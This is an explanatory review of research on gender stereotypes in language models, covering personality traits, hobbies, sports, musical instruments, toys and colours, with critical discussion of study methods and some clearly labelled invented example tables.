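Most gender stereotypes about personality involve two kinds of traits. People tend to expect women to have communal traits, which show care and warmth, such as being gentle or sensitive to other people's feelings. They tend to expect men to have agentic traits, which show drive and assertiveness, such as being ambitious or inclined to take charge. Language models reproduce some of this division, but several of their strongest associations concern looks, and in some tests whether a trait is good or bad matters more than whether it is communal or agentic.

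### Communal and agentic traits

In 1974, the American psychologist Sandra Bem published the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, a questionnaire based on this division. She asked students how desirable various traits were in American society for a man and for a woman, and used their answers to choose 20 "feminine" traits, such as compassionate and gentle, and 20 "masculine" ones, such as ambitious and assertive. The lists therefore record what some Americans in the 1970s thought women and men should be like, which may differ from what they were actually like. People who take the questionnaire rate how well each trait describes them, and they can score high on both lists.

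The Stereotype Content Model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, describes stereotypes of any social group on two scales, warmth and competence. Warmth is close to the communal traits, but competence only partly overlaps with the agentic ones. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) lists "assertive" and "competitive" as competence words alongside "intelligent" and "efficient", although someone can be intelligent without being assertive.

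Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people how society sees seven groups. Women got the highest ratings for warmth and men the highest for competence. The words participants most often supplied for women were "emotional", "caring", "nurturing", "weak" and "insecure", while those for men included "strong", "leader", "confident" and "aggressive". Three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B) also rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. But the questions were about society's views, so a correct answer had to reflect the stereotypes. The ratings don't establish that a model would apply the stereotypes itself, for example by assuming that a friend who likes helping people is a woman.

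### How much women and men differ

Psychologists usually measure personality on five scales, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) summarises the research on gender differences in these traits. On average, women score higher than men on agreeableness and lower on emotional stability. The paper describes the difference in emotional stability as medium-sized, and the differences in extraversion, conscientiousness and openness as small or close to zero.

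A medium difference is conventionally half a standard deviation, which leaves a great deal of overlap. If women score that much higher than men on some trait, the scores follow a bell curve, and there are as many women as men, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time. Women would make up about 60% of the top half and about 71% of the top tenth.

These percentages roughly indicate how much skew a real difference could justify. A model that writes "she" 95% of the time after "My friend is compassionate" goes far beyond a 60 to 40 split. A modest difference in averages produces a larger imbalance at the extremes, so a prompt about the most compassionate person someone has ever met could justify more skew than one about a compassionate friend.

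The human data come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. A woman who grew up hearing that women are caring may rate herself as more caring, so the data can't completely separate fact from stereotype. The Big Five also don't cover traits such as gracefulness.

### Looks, leadership and care

Dong and colleagues reportedly found that "elegant" and "graceful" were the most gendered traits in the "My friend" probe. Both words describe how someone looks or moves at least as much as their personality.

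*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, a study of older GPT models, also found a strong association between women and looks. Researchers asked ChatGPT to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences of the form "___ is the most intelligent person I have ever seen", testing 108 descriptive words ten times each in English, Chinese and Japanese. ChatGPT chose "she" much more often for words about appearance, and "he" more often for words about being outstanding and for words about personal qualities. It chose "he" and "she" about equally often for communal words.

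The communal words did look gendered when the researchers reversed the task. They described a person, such as a 20-year-old doctor called Joseph or Ashley, and had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 pick the ten most fitting words from a list. The models chose communal words more often for women than for men in nearly all of the six languages tested.

A default preference for "he" could explain both results, because it would offset any association between communal words and "she" when ChatGPT fills in the pronoun. If the prompt already gives the person's gender, the default would have no influence and the association would show. The researchers didn't measure this default, so the explanation is a guess.

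Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, did allow for the default. They tested 24 models in 30 European languages on sentences expressing 16 common stereotypes. They machine-translated these sentences from GEST, an earlier English collection of 3,565 sentences such as "I am emotional". Professional translators checked samples and agreed with the gender labels 95.9% of the time.

The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence. Slovak marks the speaker's gender on the adjective, so the two versions of "I am emotional" are "Som emotívny" and "Som emotívna". English adjectives don't show gender, so the researchers added "he said" or "she said" after the sentence. They averaged the results for each stereotype and compared each average with a baseline, the average over seven female and seven male stereotypes.

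Across models and languages, the strongest stereotypes about women were that they are beautiful, empathetic and neat. The strongest about men were that they are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The psychological theories also link care with women and leadership with men, but beauty belongs to neither group of traits. The models mostly did not show the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers or that men are sexual. Sentences about being sexual leaned feminine instead, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to the way people write about women.

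The scores are better for ranking stereotypes than for judging their size. The researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities over all the tokens in a sentence, so a strong preference that affects only one word can produce a score near 0.5. For example, if a model assigns "she" four times the probability of "he" in a ten-token sentence and gives the other tokens the same probabilities in both versions, the feminine version scores only about 0.53 and the masculine one 0.47.

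Larger models generally stereotyped more. In five Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 13 of the 16 stereotypes grew stronger with size. Training the models to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken the stereotypes, and sometimes strengthened them. Rowe and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns in text, including stereotypes.

### When the associations are weak

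Shrestha and colleagues found much less. They tested seven models of the older fill-in-the-blank kind, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each test sentence combined a trait with a word from one of 94 gendered pairs, as in "my mother is cautious" and "my father is cautious". The traits covered the Big Five and four aspects of character: empathy, order, resourcefulness and serenity. The researchers used Kurita and colleagues' correction for the default, then calculated how much of the variation in the scores gender explained.

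In most cases, it explained less than 9%, which the researchers call small, and often less than 1%, which they treat as no bias. Both ALBERT models counted as unbiased between women and men. The larger RoBERTa model linked most of the positive traits more with women, whereas the larger BERT model linked most of them, including empathy, more with men. In a trial with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no significant difference between women and men.

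The choice of sentences probably explains much of the contrast with EuroGEST. The GEST sentences express particular stereotypes, while Shrestha and colleagues took their words from psychologists' lists for describing anyone's personality. Many of those words, such as "calm" or "cautious", have no obvious gender. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In the larger BERT model, the gender difference for empathy was 2.49 in plain sentences such as "my mother is cautious", but 0.07 in sentences containing the word "personality".

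Shrestha and colleagues also compare the models with people, calling the larger BERT model's difference in emotional stability small and the human difference medium. But these labels probably come from different scales. A difference of half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size explains about 6% of the variation, which is small on their own scale. The figure for BERT was 4.1%, so the gap between the model and people may be narrower than the labels suggest. Even then, the comparison is between variation in a model's scores and variation among people.

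Models also follow the stereotypes only part of the time when they write freely. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* covers about 148,000 children's stories by two GPT-4o models and three DeepSeek R1 models. Some prompts asked for a simple story, while others also named one or more traits, such as assertiveness or empathy. The researchers counted male and female words, including names, and checked whether adding a trait shifted the balance in the direction psychologists would expect. It did in 60.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 64.7%.

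GPT-4o's stories contained more male words than female ones on average, even when the prompt named a trait stereotyped as female, such as empathy or caring. With no trait in the prompt, about 72% of the gendered words were male. A single trait stereotyped as male raised this to about 76%, and one stereotyped as female lowered it to about 61%. However, the count covers the whole story and doesn't show which character had the trait. A story about a boy and his caring mother could easily contain mostly male words.

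### Good traits and bad traits

Traits differ in tone as well as content, and tone can have the larger effect. Some of the clearest evidence comes from vision-and-language assistants, models that answer questions about pictures. For *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), researchers showed 22 openly available models 5,000 photographs of adults, half women and half men. They had first used another model to remove pictures that hinted at a job.

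The researchers then asked the models whether the person in each picture had a certain trait, such as honesty. They used ten positive and ten negative traits and varied each question's wording. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". "Unsure" is the sensible answer, since nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is honest. However, 12 of the 22 models favoured it in fewer than 15% of cases. For each trait, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" between pictures of women and pictures of men.

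The traits that leaned most towards women were friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous and passionate. Of the ten that leaned most towards men, eight were negative, including irritable, stubborn, arrogant and greedy, and the other two were humble and wise. In 21 of the models, more than 60% of the traits showed a statistically significant gender difference. Some of these differences may be small, because even a slight difference can be significant with thousands of pictures.

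To check whether the positive words on the list just happened to be ones people use for women, the researchers tested 24 adjectives that an earlier study had found to be more common with male or female nouns. Eight were consistently assigned to women, all of them positive, including "brave" and "courteous", which writers use more for men. Ten were consistently assigned to men, and only one of those, "powerful", was positive. The four that leaned most towards men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful", all of which writers use more for women. For these words, being positive or negative evidently mattered more than which gender writers usually use them for.

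The photographs may explain part of the result. If the women smiled more than the men, a model could call the women friendly and the men moody because of their expressions. The researchers filtered the pictures for signs of a job, but not for facial expressions. Unlike a gender-neutral prompt, this test also lets the model see the person, so it measures which traits the model attributes to women and men. The "My friend" probe measures which gender the model attributes to a trait.

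The same models' answers about 21 work skills only partly followed the division into communal and agentic traits. They linked leadership and working under pressure with men, in line with the stereotype. But they linked multitasking and effective planning with women, and didn't link working independently with men.

The children's stories show a similar preference for women when a trait is positive. When the prompts contained only negative traits, male-stereotyped traits moved the stories towards male characters. When the traits were positive, even male-stereotyped ones moved the stories slightly towards female characters, except in the smallest model. The researchers connect this with the "women-are-wonderful" effect, a 1994 finding that people tend to see women more favourably than men.

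Older models don't fit this pattern. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT linked most good traits and most bad ones with "he". Shrestha and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the larger RoBERTa model. When they tested only positive words, the model linked extraversion more with women, with a score of −0.76. The score shrank to −0.07 when they added negative words with their scores reversed, so that linking women with being withdrawn would count against linking them with being outgoing.

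The two could cancel out only if the model linked both outgoing and withdrawn people more with women. A test that used only the positive words would have shown an association between women and sociability, when the model was mostly linking women with trait words in general. The differences also cancelled out for every other trait that had shown a clear lean, except resourcefulness, where about half of the difference remained. Any test of traits therefore needs words from both ends of a scale.

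### Giving the model a personality

Users often ask a chatbot to play a character, and the character's personality can affect how stereotyped the text sounds. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), Kumar, Gautam and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek R1, write 23,400 short texts. In a typical prompt, they asked the model to write a patient report as a female nurse in India with a certain personality. The personalities were high and low versions of nine traits. Six came from a standard personality scale, and the other three were Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy.

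The researchers scored texts using embeddings rather than by counting pronouns. They compared each sentence with about 200 male-stereotyped words, such as "decisive" and "dominates", and about 200 female-stereotyped ones, such as "empathetic" and "supports". A sentence scored as male if it was closer to the male words, and each text got the score of its most extreme sentence.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy made the texts sound more stereotypically male, while openness and emotionality made them sound more female. The effects went in the same direction in both languages but were smaller in Hindi. Several personality traits changed the score more than calling the character a man or a woman did.

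The Machiavellian prompt describes someone who strategically steers other people, so a model that follows it will write about control, and words about control are on the male list. The gender label gives the model much less to write about, which makes the comparison less surprising. The result shows that personality prompts change how stereotyped the language is, but it doesn't mean the models associate manipulative people with men.

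The effect of kinder traits is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. In its detailed results, agreeableness and honesty-humility made texts sound more male, but according to a later passage, prosocial traits had the opposite effect. In the thesis behind the paper, Kumar and Gautam (2026) report that honesty-humility weakened the bias. The findings on Machiavellianism and psychopathy are safer to rely on because they are consistent across these accounts.

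### Is a flattering stereotype still a bias?

Many of these associations are complimentary. For example, a model might assume that an empathetic friend is a woman, or describe women as generous. It's reasonable to ask whether this is a problem.

One argument for leaving pleasant associations such as "generous" alone is that they demean nobody. The usual concern about stereotypes in text is that they degrade a group, as "hysterical" does. Some of the compliments also have a basis in fact, since women score somewhat higher than men on agreeableness on average. Removing every pleasant association might make a model's writing blander without protecting anyone.

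But a compliment to one group can imply a criticism of another. The vision-and-language assistants that were more likely to call women friendly were also more likely to call men arrogant and greedy. Someone who looks only at the descriptions of women will see flattery and miss the worse descriptions of the men in the photographs, which are based on no better evidence.

Positive stereotypes can also lead to unequal opportunities. If a model describes women as warm and men as leaders, both descriptions are positive. Warmth may help someone make friends, but an employer choosing a manager is likely to value leadership more. Ostrow and Lopez cite psychological research in which a group's perceived warmth and competence were correlated with how people treated its members.

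A flattering stereotype can also become an expectation. One of the strongest stereotypes in EuroGEST is that women are neat. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* cites a 2021 study of housework by Thébaud and colleagues, which suggests that people expect women to keep a cleaner home and may judge them more harshly if they don't.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "bias". If bias means inferring gender from a description that doesn't state it, flattering associations count. If it means harm, whether they count depends on how the model is used. Writing "she" for a kind friend in one short story does little damage, but describing female job applicants as kind and male ones as capable could keep someone from getting a job. It makes sense to measure flattering associations like any others and to judge their harm separately for each use.

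### The case of "assertive"

"Assertive" is a masculine item in Bem's inventory and a competence word in Ostrow and Lopez's list, so a model might well write "he" after "My friend is assertive". People can also judge the trait differently in women and men. Laurie Rudman and other psychologists have described a backlash effect, in which people see assertive women as competent but less likeable than men who behave the same way.

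A pronoun test can't detect whether a model treats the same trait as a strength in a man and a flaw in a woman. A model that writes "he" and "she" equally often for assertive friends would look perfectly balanced on a measure such as GLD, even if it goes on to say that people respect the men and find the women difficult.

Testing for backlash requires giving the model both the gender and the trait and asking for a judgement. In this invented example, a model rates how likeable four colleagues are on a scale from 1 to 10:

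| | Gentle | Assertive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Woman | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The model rates a woman one point lower if she is assertive rather than gentle, but gives a man the same rating either way. Comparing only the assertive colleagues would miss this difference, because both get a 7 and the model generally rates women favourably. Ratings of a man and a woman with no trait mentioned would help to establish whether the model lowers the woman's rating for being assertive or raises it for being gentle.

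Models may not share the human reaction. The vision-and-language assistants linked "arrogant" and "stubborn" with men, so some models might judge an assertive man more harshly than an assertive woman. Which of the two a model judges more harshly could also vary with the task, as the default gender skew does.

Kumar and colleagues asked a language model for texts by a male and a female domestic worker with the same highly psychopathic personality, and the trait took different forms. The woman planned to secretly sell her employer's cooking oil and put extra spices in the food to cause a stomach ache. The man wanted to order biryani at the household's expense and show his employers who was boss. These texts match a familiar stereotype that women are aggressive in secret and men in the open, though one pair can't establish a pattern.

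## Hobbies, sports and play

Leisure activities include hobbies such as knitting and kayaking, sports, musical instruments and, for children, toys. In test prompts, a person may like running, train for wrestling competitions every week, or be able to do something, as in "The member who can ... is a ..." from *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*. These differences matter because someone can love football without ever playing it. Many hobbies are also jobs, which is a bigger complication.

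### Separating the hobby from the job

Dong and colleagues' lists for the "My friend" probe include carpentry, baking, writing and cooking as hobbies, and carpenter, baker, writer and cook as jobs. The hobby coding also closely matches the job developer. If a model writes "he" after "My friend likes carpentry", it may be drawing on what it has learned about carpenters. The sentence could also describe a carpenter who likes the work.

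A researcher could compare the pronouns a model produces after "My friend is a carpenter" and "My friend does carpentry for fun". If the job changes the pronouns much more than the hobby does, the gender association is mainly with the job. If both have the same effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the association may have begun with either the job or the hobby and spread to the other.

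Hobby and job pairs with conflicting stereotypes would be more informative. Cooking is in the half of the hobby list that seems to contain female stereotypes, but cook is in the male half of the job list. If "she" is more probable than "he" after "My friend likes cooking", but less probable after "My friend is a cook", the hobby's association can't simply come from the job.

A model may also react to a word regardless of how the person in the prompt relates to it. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* with 124 gendered concepts, including hobbies, sports and jobs. Some prompts described a person engaging with the concept, as in "Someone enjoys knitting", while others only mentioned it as part of the scene, as in "Someone saw an advertisement for knitting". The researchers asked nine models for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for similar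 prompts without a gendered concept.

Across all the concepts, mentioning a concept had 73% of the effect of saying that the person engaged with it. For concepts stereotyped as female, a mention raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. The researchers also compared the probabilities of male and female words in four of the models, where mentions and statements of engagement each roughly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender.

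The female concepts had larger effects than the male ones, but the comparison prompts may partly explain this. Even neutral activities and places usually made female words somewhat more likely than the comparison prompts did. That would inflate the results for knitting and reduce those for woodworking. Chen, West and Gonen also combine the results for hobbies and jobs, so their experiment doesn't show which has the larger effect.

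Their design does suggest a third prompt for the carpentry test, in which the friend merely walks past a workshop. The figures in this example are invented:

| Prompt | "he" to "she" | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No activity or job given | 2 to 1 | none |
| My friend walked past a carpentry workshop | 4 to 1 | 2 times |
| My friend does carpentry for fun | 6 to 1 | 3 times |
| My friend is a carpenter | 18 to 1 | 9 times |

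In this example, mentioning carpentry doubles the ratio of "he" to "she". Doing carpentry for fun multiplies the ratio by only a further 1.5, while the ratio for the job is three times the ratio for the hobby. A real test would need a separate baseline for each kind of sentence, such as "My friend walked past a building" for the sentence about the workshop.

### Crafts, outdoor activities and instruments

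In 2023, Dong and colleagues found that sewing, woodworking and quilting were the most gendered of their 40 hobbies for Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model. Woodworking may owe some of its score to a job, since carpenter was among the five most gendered occupations in the same test. A job is less likely to explain quilting's score, because few people quilt for a living. The researchers also didn't list carpentry among the most gendered hobbies, although the word is closer to "carpenter" than "woodworking" is.

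Hiking, kayaking and fishing were less gendered than the researchers expected, given the traditional link between outdoor activities and masculinity. The result for hiking is less clear, because they list it between jewellery making and quilting, in what appears to be the female half of the list.

These scores are divergences, so kayaking, like the harp sentence, could score low because the model is unlikely to use a gender word next, even if it would nearly always call a kayaker "he". The scores also don't show which gender the model favoured, so a high score for woodworking doesn't by itself establish that the model linked it with men.

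The harp also stands out in *Symphony of Bias* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that tested ten newer models on 22 musical instruments. The researchers described someone playing or practising an instrument and asked how likely the person was to be male, female or non-binary, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They based the expected stereotypes on earlier research and a survey of 47 people. The female-associated instruments included the harp, flute and violin, and the male-associated ones included drums, the trumpet and the electric guitar.

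The models' answers matched the stereotypes in 92% of cases, most consistently for the harp and drums. But the prompt encouraged guessing by telling the model that it was an experienced specialist in analysing behaviour and had to judge the people entirely by their behaviour, although practising the flute reveals nothing about gender. The percentage could also be high even if the models only slightly preferred the stereotypical answer in each case.

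The match was closest when the text named the instrument, weaker when the model was given a picture of it and weakest when it was given a recording. The researchers suggest that sound conveys less of the stereotype. However, they used five models for text, three for pictures and two for sound, so differences between the models could also explain the result.

### Sports

In Kalhor and Bahrak's naming test, all the models gave almost no female names to characters interested in football, basketball, wrestling or boxing, in both Persian and English. They gave many more to characters interested in gymnastics or figure skating. For swimming and tennis, the mix of male and female names was more balanced in English than in Persian, and the researchers note that both sports are generally less accessible to women in Iran.

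Football complicates the comparison between languages, because the word can mean American football in English but normally means soccer in Persian. Names can also suit a sport for reasons other than gender. One of the published answers for figure skating is "Elsa", the name of the queen with ice powers in Disney's *Frozen*. A model might choose it because of the ice, but the researchers' method would still count it as evidence that the model links figure skating with women.

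Some of the male names may reflect a general tendency to treat men as the default in sport. *Sports and Women's Sports* (2025) reports that, in a test based on Olympic results, models knew about as much about women's events as about men's. But when a question didn't specify the men's or women's event, they tended to give the men's results or an answer closer to them. The paper compares this with the American basketball leagues, where only the women's league has a gender in its name. A male default could contribute to the results for basketball and boxing, but it can't explain why gymnastics and figure skating produced more female names.

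### Do models exaggerate the real differences?

To tell whether the names exaggerate real differences, researchers would need to know what share of the people interested in each sport are women. Kalhor and Bahrak cite research on how men and women differ in playing and watching sport, but they don't compare their names with participation figures. Dong and colleagues don't compare their results with participation in hobbies either, and Farsi and colleagues compare their models with beliefs about instruments, not with who plays them. The size of any exaggeration is therefore unknown.

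For some sports, though, the names are so one-sided that exaggeration is very likely. Suppose 10% of people interested in a sport are women, and a model chooses female names at that rate. The chance of it producing two or fewer female names in 100 runs is only about 0.2%. If the true share were 3%, it would produce no female names in 100 runs about 5% of the time. So near-zero results are realistic only if women make up at most a few per cent of those interested.

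That is hard to believe for basketball, which many girls play in American schools and which has a professional women's league. Football is similar if the model takes the word to mean soccer. The exaggeration may be smaller for wrestling and boxing, but without participation figures this is only a guess.

Kalhor and Bahrak do provide a real-world comparison for academic subjects, citing UNESCO figures that put women at about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran. Gemini 2.0 Flash nevertheless produced no female names for engineering and technology in Persian, reversing the real difference rather than exaggerating it.

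As with pronouns, always picking the most likely answer can make a moderate preference look extreme. Havinga (2026) studied decision models in *When the Top Answer Decides*. These models assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers so that other software can act on the most likely one. One model, clef-flash, guessed who wrote eight children's sentences that contained no clue to gender. Leaving other answers aside, it gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 and "boy" 0.41. But when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. Something similar may have happened with the names for some sports.

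### Verbs, objects and occupations

A description of an activity often contains a verb and an object, and either could affect the pronoun a model chooses. Sabir and Sharma tried to separate the effects of the verb and object from those of occupations with a data set called GenderLexicon. It contains 837 sentences, such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him", each in three versions with "him", "her" and "them". ChatGPT wrote the sentences, and three people corrected them.

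In another version, "someone" replaces the occupation. For the sentence about the recipe, GPT-2 XL's split between "him" and "her" was 0.47 to 0.53 with "chef" and 0.35 to 0.65 with "someone". Across the data set, removing the occupation lowered the share of "him" from 0.51 to 0.40. These figures come directly from the model's probabilities and suggest that the jobs, taken together, made "him" more likely.

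To separate the verb from the object, the researchers adjusted the probability of each pronoun with a formula:

Score = P^(1 − s)

P is the language model's probability for the pronoun, and s is the similarity between the pronoun and one chosen word, such as "recipe" or "crafted", measured with word embeddings. Since P is less than 1, a higher similarity raises the score.

In an invented example, "him" and "her" both have a probability of 0.04, and "recipe" has a similarity of 0.2 to "her" and 0.1 to "him". The scores are 0.076 for "her" and 0.055 for "him", so "her" gets 58% of the total. If both pronouns had a probability of 0.0001, the same similarities would give "her" 72%. The result therefore depends partly on how likely the pronouns are to appear.

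With GPT-2 XL, objects leaned towards "her" in all five sets of embeddings, at 53% to 64%. Sabir and Sharma conclude that verbs lean towards men, but this finding is much weaker, because the share of "him" was only 46% to 55% and two of the five sets favoured "her". When "someone" replaced the occupation, all five sets favoured "her" for verbs as well. Verbs did lean strongly towards "him" in the WinoBias sentences, at 81% to 93%, but GPT-2 XL already favoured "him" there, at 77%, before any adjustment.

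The researchers also tried newer models, including Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, with two sets of embeddings. Adjusting for the object moved the result towards "her" by 3 to 13 percentage points, while adjusting for the verb moved it by at most 3. But using a newer language model changes only P. The difference between "recipe" and "crafted" in the formula still comes from the older embeddings, so these results don't show how strongly each word influences Llama 3.1 itself.

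*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models it covers, verbs were 0.29 standard deviations more associated with men than nouns were, and adverbs 0.33. The paper connects this with the stereotype that men are more active. These differences are fairly small and apply to words in general, so they don't show that models treat any particular hobby as masculine. They could still affect tests of hobbies, since "My friend often paints" might produce slightly more male pronouns than "My friend likes painting".

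### Toys and recommendations in newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten recent models on sentences that a young child might have written. One sentence was about a doll called Molly, and its counterpart was about a Superman action figure. Other sentences were about hobbies, sports, films, colours or personality traits. The researchers asked each model to imagine the writer and give the writer's name, age and gender, and they repeated each prompt ten times.

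They scored the answers from 0, if the model always followed the stereotype, to 1, if it always gave the opposite gender. A non-binary writer counted as 0.5. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Sentences stereotyped as female | Sentences stereotyped as male |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
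| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 followed the stereotypes about nine times out of ten for both the male and female sentences. Qwen3.6 always chose a boy for the male sentences but departed from the stereotype in about a quarter of the female ones, which suggests a general bias towards boys. Mistral Small 4 leaned towards girls.

The scores make the models look slightly more stereotyped than they were, because 3 of the 20 sentences in each group stated the writer's gender. If GPT-5.5 always got those right, its scores for the remaining sentences would be about 0.12 and 0.11. Bolzoni and Capraro also combine all the topics, so the scores don't separate toys and sports from colours and traits.

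The prompt asked for a gender, which may have led the models to guess when they otherwise wouldn't have. Havinga found a large effect of this kind with the eight sentences that gave no clue to gender. When "can't tell" was an option, four of the six decision models, including clef-flash, chose it for all eight. Without that option, clef-flash had mostly answered "girl". A sentence about a doll might still lead the models to guess, because it gives them a stereotype to follow.

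A language model may infer users' gender when they ask for recommendations, even though they don't usually ask it to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three openly available models. The simulated users asked for advice about hobbies, food, drinks and personality traits, for example by saying they really liked an activity and wanted recommendations. Some stated their gender at the start and then mentioned interests stereotypically associated with another gender.

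The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the user's gender from the model's internal calculations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when a user's interests conflicted with stereotypes about the gender they had given. The models rarely named the stereotyped gender when the user asked directly about their own gender. But when the user asked for something that depended on their gender, such as a story about themselves, Gemma 2 9B mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers than after neutral conversations. The conversations mixed all four topics, so hobbies account for an unknown part of the effect.

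Recommendations can also differ when the model knows the person's gender, as it often would when asked for gift ideas. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) looked for words unusually common in the recommendations for each group. "Skincare" and "fragrance" stood out in the comparison by gender, but the recommendations for men had no distinctive words. The paper suggests that men may have received more general recommendations. That would fit a tendency to treat men as the default customer, but a list with no distinctive words could still consist mostly of stereotypically male products that the model also recommends to everyone else.

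## Colours

"Pink is for girls" can mean that girls like pink more than boys do, which is a claim about preferences, or that people think of pink as feminine, which is a stereotype. Adults can agree that pink is feminine even if few women would choose it as their favourite colour. A model that writes "she" after "My friend likes pink" might reflect either the preference or the stereotype, and how much it exaggerates depends on which one it is compared with.

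### Which colours people prefer

Jonauskaite, Dael and colleagues (2019), in *Pink for Girls, Red for Boys, and Blue for Both Genders*, asked 129 Swiss children aged 10 to 14 and 179 Swiss university students to pick their favourite colour from any that a computer screen could display. The table gives the percentages for three groups of colours, and the female share of the people who chose each, calculated from those percentages as if there were equal numbers of each sex.

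| Favourite colour | Girls | Boys | Girls' share | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink or purple | 26.2% | 1.5% | 95% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 61% |
| Blue | 55.7% | 41.2% | 57% | 40.2% | 39.1% | 51% |
| Red | 6.6% | 23.5% | 22% | 29.3% | 16.1% | 65% |

A preference for pink or purple is strong evidence of a child's gender but weak evidence of an adult's. Only 16 adults chose these colours, and the difference between women and men was not statistically significant. Blue was popular with everyone, so a preference for it gives almost no information about gender. More boys than girls chose red, but among adults, more women than men did.

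The gap among children may come as much from boys avoiding pink as from girls liking it. Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural Components of Sex Differences in Color Preference*, had children aged 4 to 11 choose five times between something pink or red and something blue. In an Australian city, girls chose pink or red 2.84 times on average, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and boys 1.14 times. The difference was 1.24 standard deviations, which is very large. But an experiment described in *The Psychologist* found a clear preference in girls, who at age four picked the pink object just under 80% of the time.

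Davis and colleagues found no significant difference in villages in Peru and Vanuatu or among foragers in the Republic of Congo, where children see little mass media and few mass-produced toys. They conclude that the preference comes from culture. The samples were small, with only 18 girls in the Congolese group, so the study could have missed a modest difference, though probably not one as large as in the Australian city.

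### Which colours people think of as feminine

The stereotype is still strong in adults, even though few women in the Swiss study chose pink. In *The colour of gender stereotyping*, Cunningham and Macrae (2011) report six experiments in which pink and blue automatically brought gender stereotypes to adults' minds and affected their impressions of men and women.

*An ERP Study of the Temporal Course of Gender–Color Stroop Effect* (2021) links colours to jobs. Chinese students sorted occupation words by gender, and they were slower and less accurate when a stereotypically male occupation appeared in pink than in blue. Such reaction times show an association, but they can't be converted into an expected share of "she".

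The convention is also fairly recent. In 1918, an American trade publication recommended pink for boys because it was "a more decided and stronger color". In 1927, *Time* magazine printed the advice of eight department stores, and Smithsonian magazine's *Unraveling the Colorful History of Why Girls Wear Pink* reports that four of them recommended pink for boys and four recommended pink for girls.

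Such examples led to a popular claim that pink and blue switched genders in the 1940s. Del Giudice (2017), in *Pink, Blue, and Gender*, found no evidence of a complete reversal. In American newspapers and magazines from 1881 to 1930, he counted 34 cases of today's convention and 28 of the reverse. Books from the same period almost always followed today's convention, and he couldn't explain the discrepancy. This convention grew stronger over the 20th century, so most of the text that language models learn from presumably follows it.

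### Colour words in ordinary text

Jonauskaite, Sutton and colleagues (2021), in *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases*, checked whether the stereotype appears in text that isn't about gender. They used GloVe word embeddings trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news articles. They scored each of the 11 basic English colour words by its similarity to the average of a list of male words, such as "he" and "his", minus its similarity to the average of a list of female words. Positive scores are masculine and negative ones feminine.

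They then compared each score with those of the 100,000 most frequent words, which accounts for any general lean toward one gender in the embeddings. A percentile of 2 means that only 2% of those words are more feminine. The table shows six of the colours and two words the researchers included as a check.

| Word | Score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| nun | −0.159 | 1 |
| pink | −0.140 | 2 |
| purple | −0.039 | 21 |
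| blue | 0.027 | 60 |
| black | 0.033 | 64 |
| brown | 0.086 | 89 |
| red | 0.091 | 91 |
| priest | 0.142 | 98 |

Pink was almost as feminine as "nun", and it was the only colour among the most extreme 5% at either end. Blue was close to both the male and the female words, so the two similarities nearly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that blue may become a masculine colour only when people contrast it with pink.

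The masculine lean of "brown" may have little to do with colour. These embeddings ignore capital letters, so the word also covers people in the news named Brown, and most people in the news have been men. The names of sports teams affect the result for "red" in a similar way. "Pink" is a much rarer surname, so its result is more convincing.

Wikipedia and news articles are also a narrow sample of English. Today's models learn from a much wider range of text, including online shops and forums, where marketing of pink and blue products could strengthen the associations.

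### What the model tests found

In the "My friend" probe of 2023, Dong and colleagues found that pink was the most gendered colour for Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model. Their score doesn't show which gender the model linked with pink, but it was probably women.

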